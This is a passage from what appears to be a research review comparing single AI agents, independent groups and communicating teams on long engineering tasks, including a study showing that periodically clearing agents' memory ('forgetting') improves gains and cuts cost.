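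On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering tasks lasting up to 12 hours, the single agent made faster progress at first. Organizations with two or four hires overtook it after about 0.4 hours and finished slightly ahead, at 19.2% and 19.8% compared with 18.5%. The organization with eight hires finished at 18.1%. The comparison omitted several independent agents, which would be a stronger baseline because the benchmark keeps the best score.

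### Clearing the agents' memory

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that single agents, independent groups and communicating teams usually stop making much progress as their histories grow. Across three team runs on a programming contest problem, the median attempt went from changing about 150 lines of code and using about 28,000 reasoning tokens to changing about 30 lines and using about 7,000 tokens.

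Some agents almost stopped trying to improve their solutions. On a task to write a faster program for a simulated processor, single agents produced no new program in 532 of 763 turns, and these turns used two-thirds of the money. One agent said it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 processor cycles, but a communicating team later produced a program that ran in 1,077.

The researchers used a simple remedy they call forgetting. At set points, the system deletes every agent's context and all the earlier programs except the best one. New agents then start from that program, with no other record of what earlier agents tried.

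Tan and colleagues tested this on the contest problem. They took agents that had stopped improving and ran each one for another 30 attempts, either with its memory intact or after forgetting. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Set-up | Starting score | Gain with memory kept | Cost | Gain after forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 880,753 | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
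| Four independent agents | 984,380 | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Communicating team of four | 951,931 | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

Forgetting (clearing memory) produced larger gains for every set-up and cost 38% to 49% less, because each call included less text. The team gained the most, but it started from a lower score. After forgetting, the independent agents still scored slightly higher than the team, at about 1,053,000 compared with 1,040,000. With only three runs of each, that difference could easily be chance, but forgetting clearly mattered more than communication on this problem.

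In the study's main comparison, a communicating team whose memory was reset three times beat four independent agents by an average of 10% across four tasks for the same money. The independent agents' memory was never reset, so the gain may not come from communication alone. Before the first reset, at equal spending, the team was 13% ahead on one task and slightly behind on the contest problem.

One run on the processor task suggests how the two methods can work together. After a reset, a new agent tried a much larger change than the team had been making. Its first version was slower than the existing program, and its second was only as fast. The agent then added a small trick from a teammate's code, and the combined program ran in 1,136 cycles, down from the previous best of 1,201.

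Restarts could also change the results of the other long experiments. In Wang and colleagues' graph classification task, the average individual agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12, so the second half of each run added almost nothing. A buyer could instead have restarted each agent from its best program after six hours, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Park and colleagues compared their teams with independent agents restarted this way.
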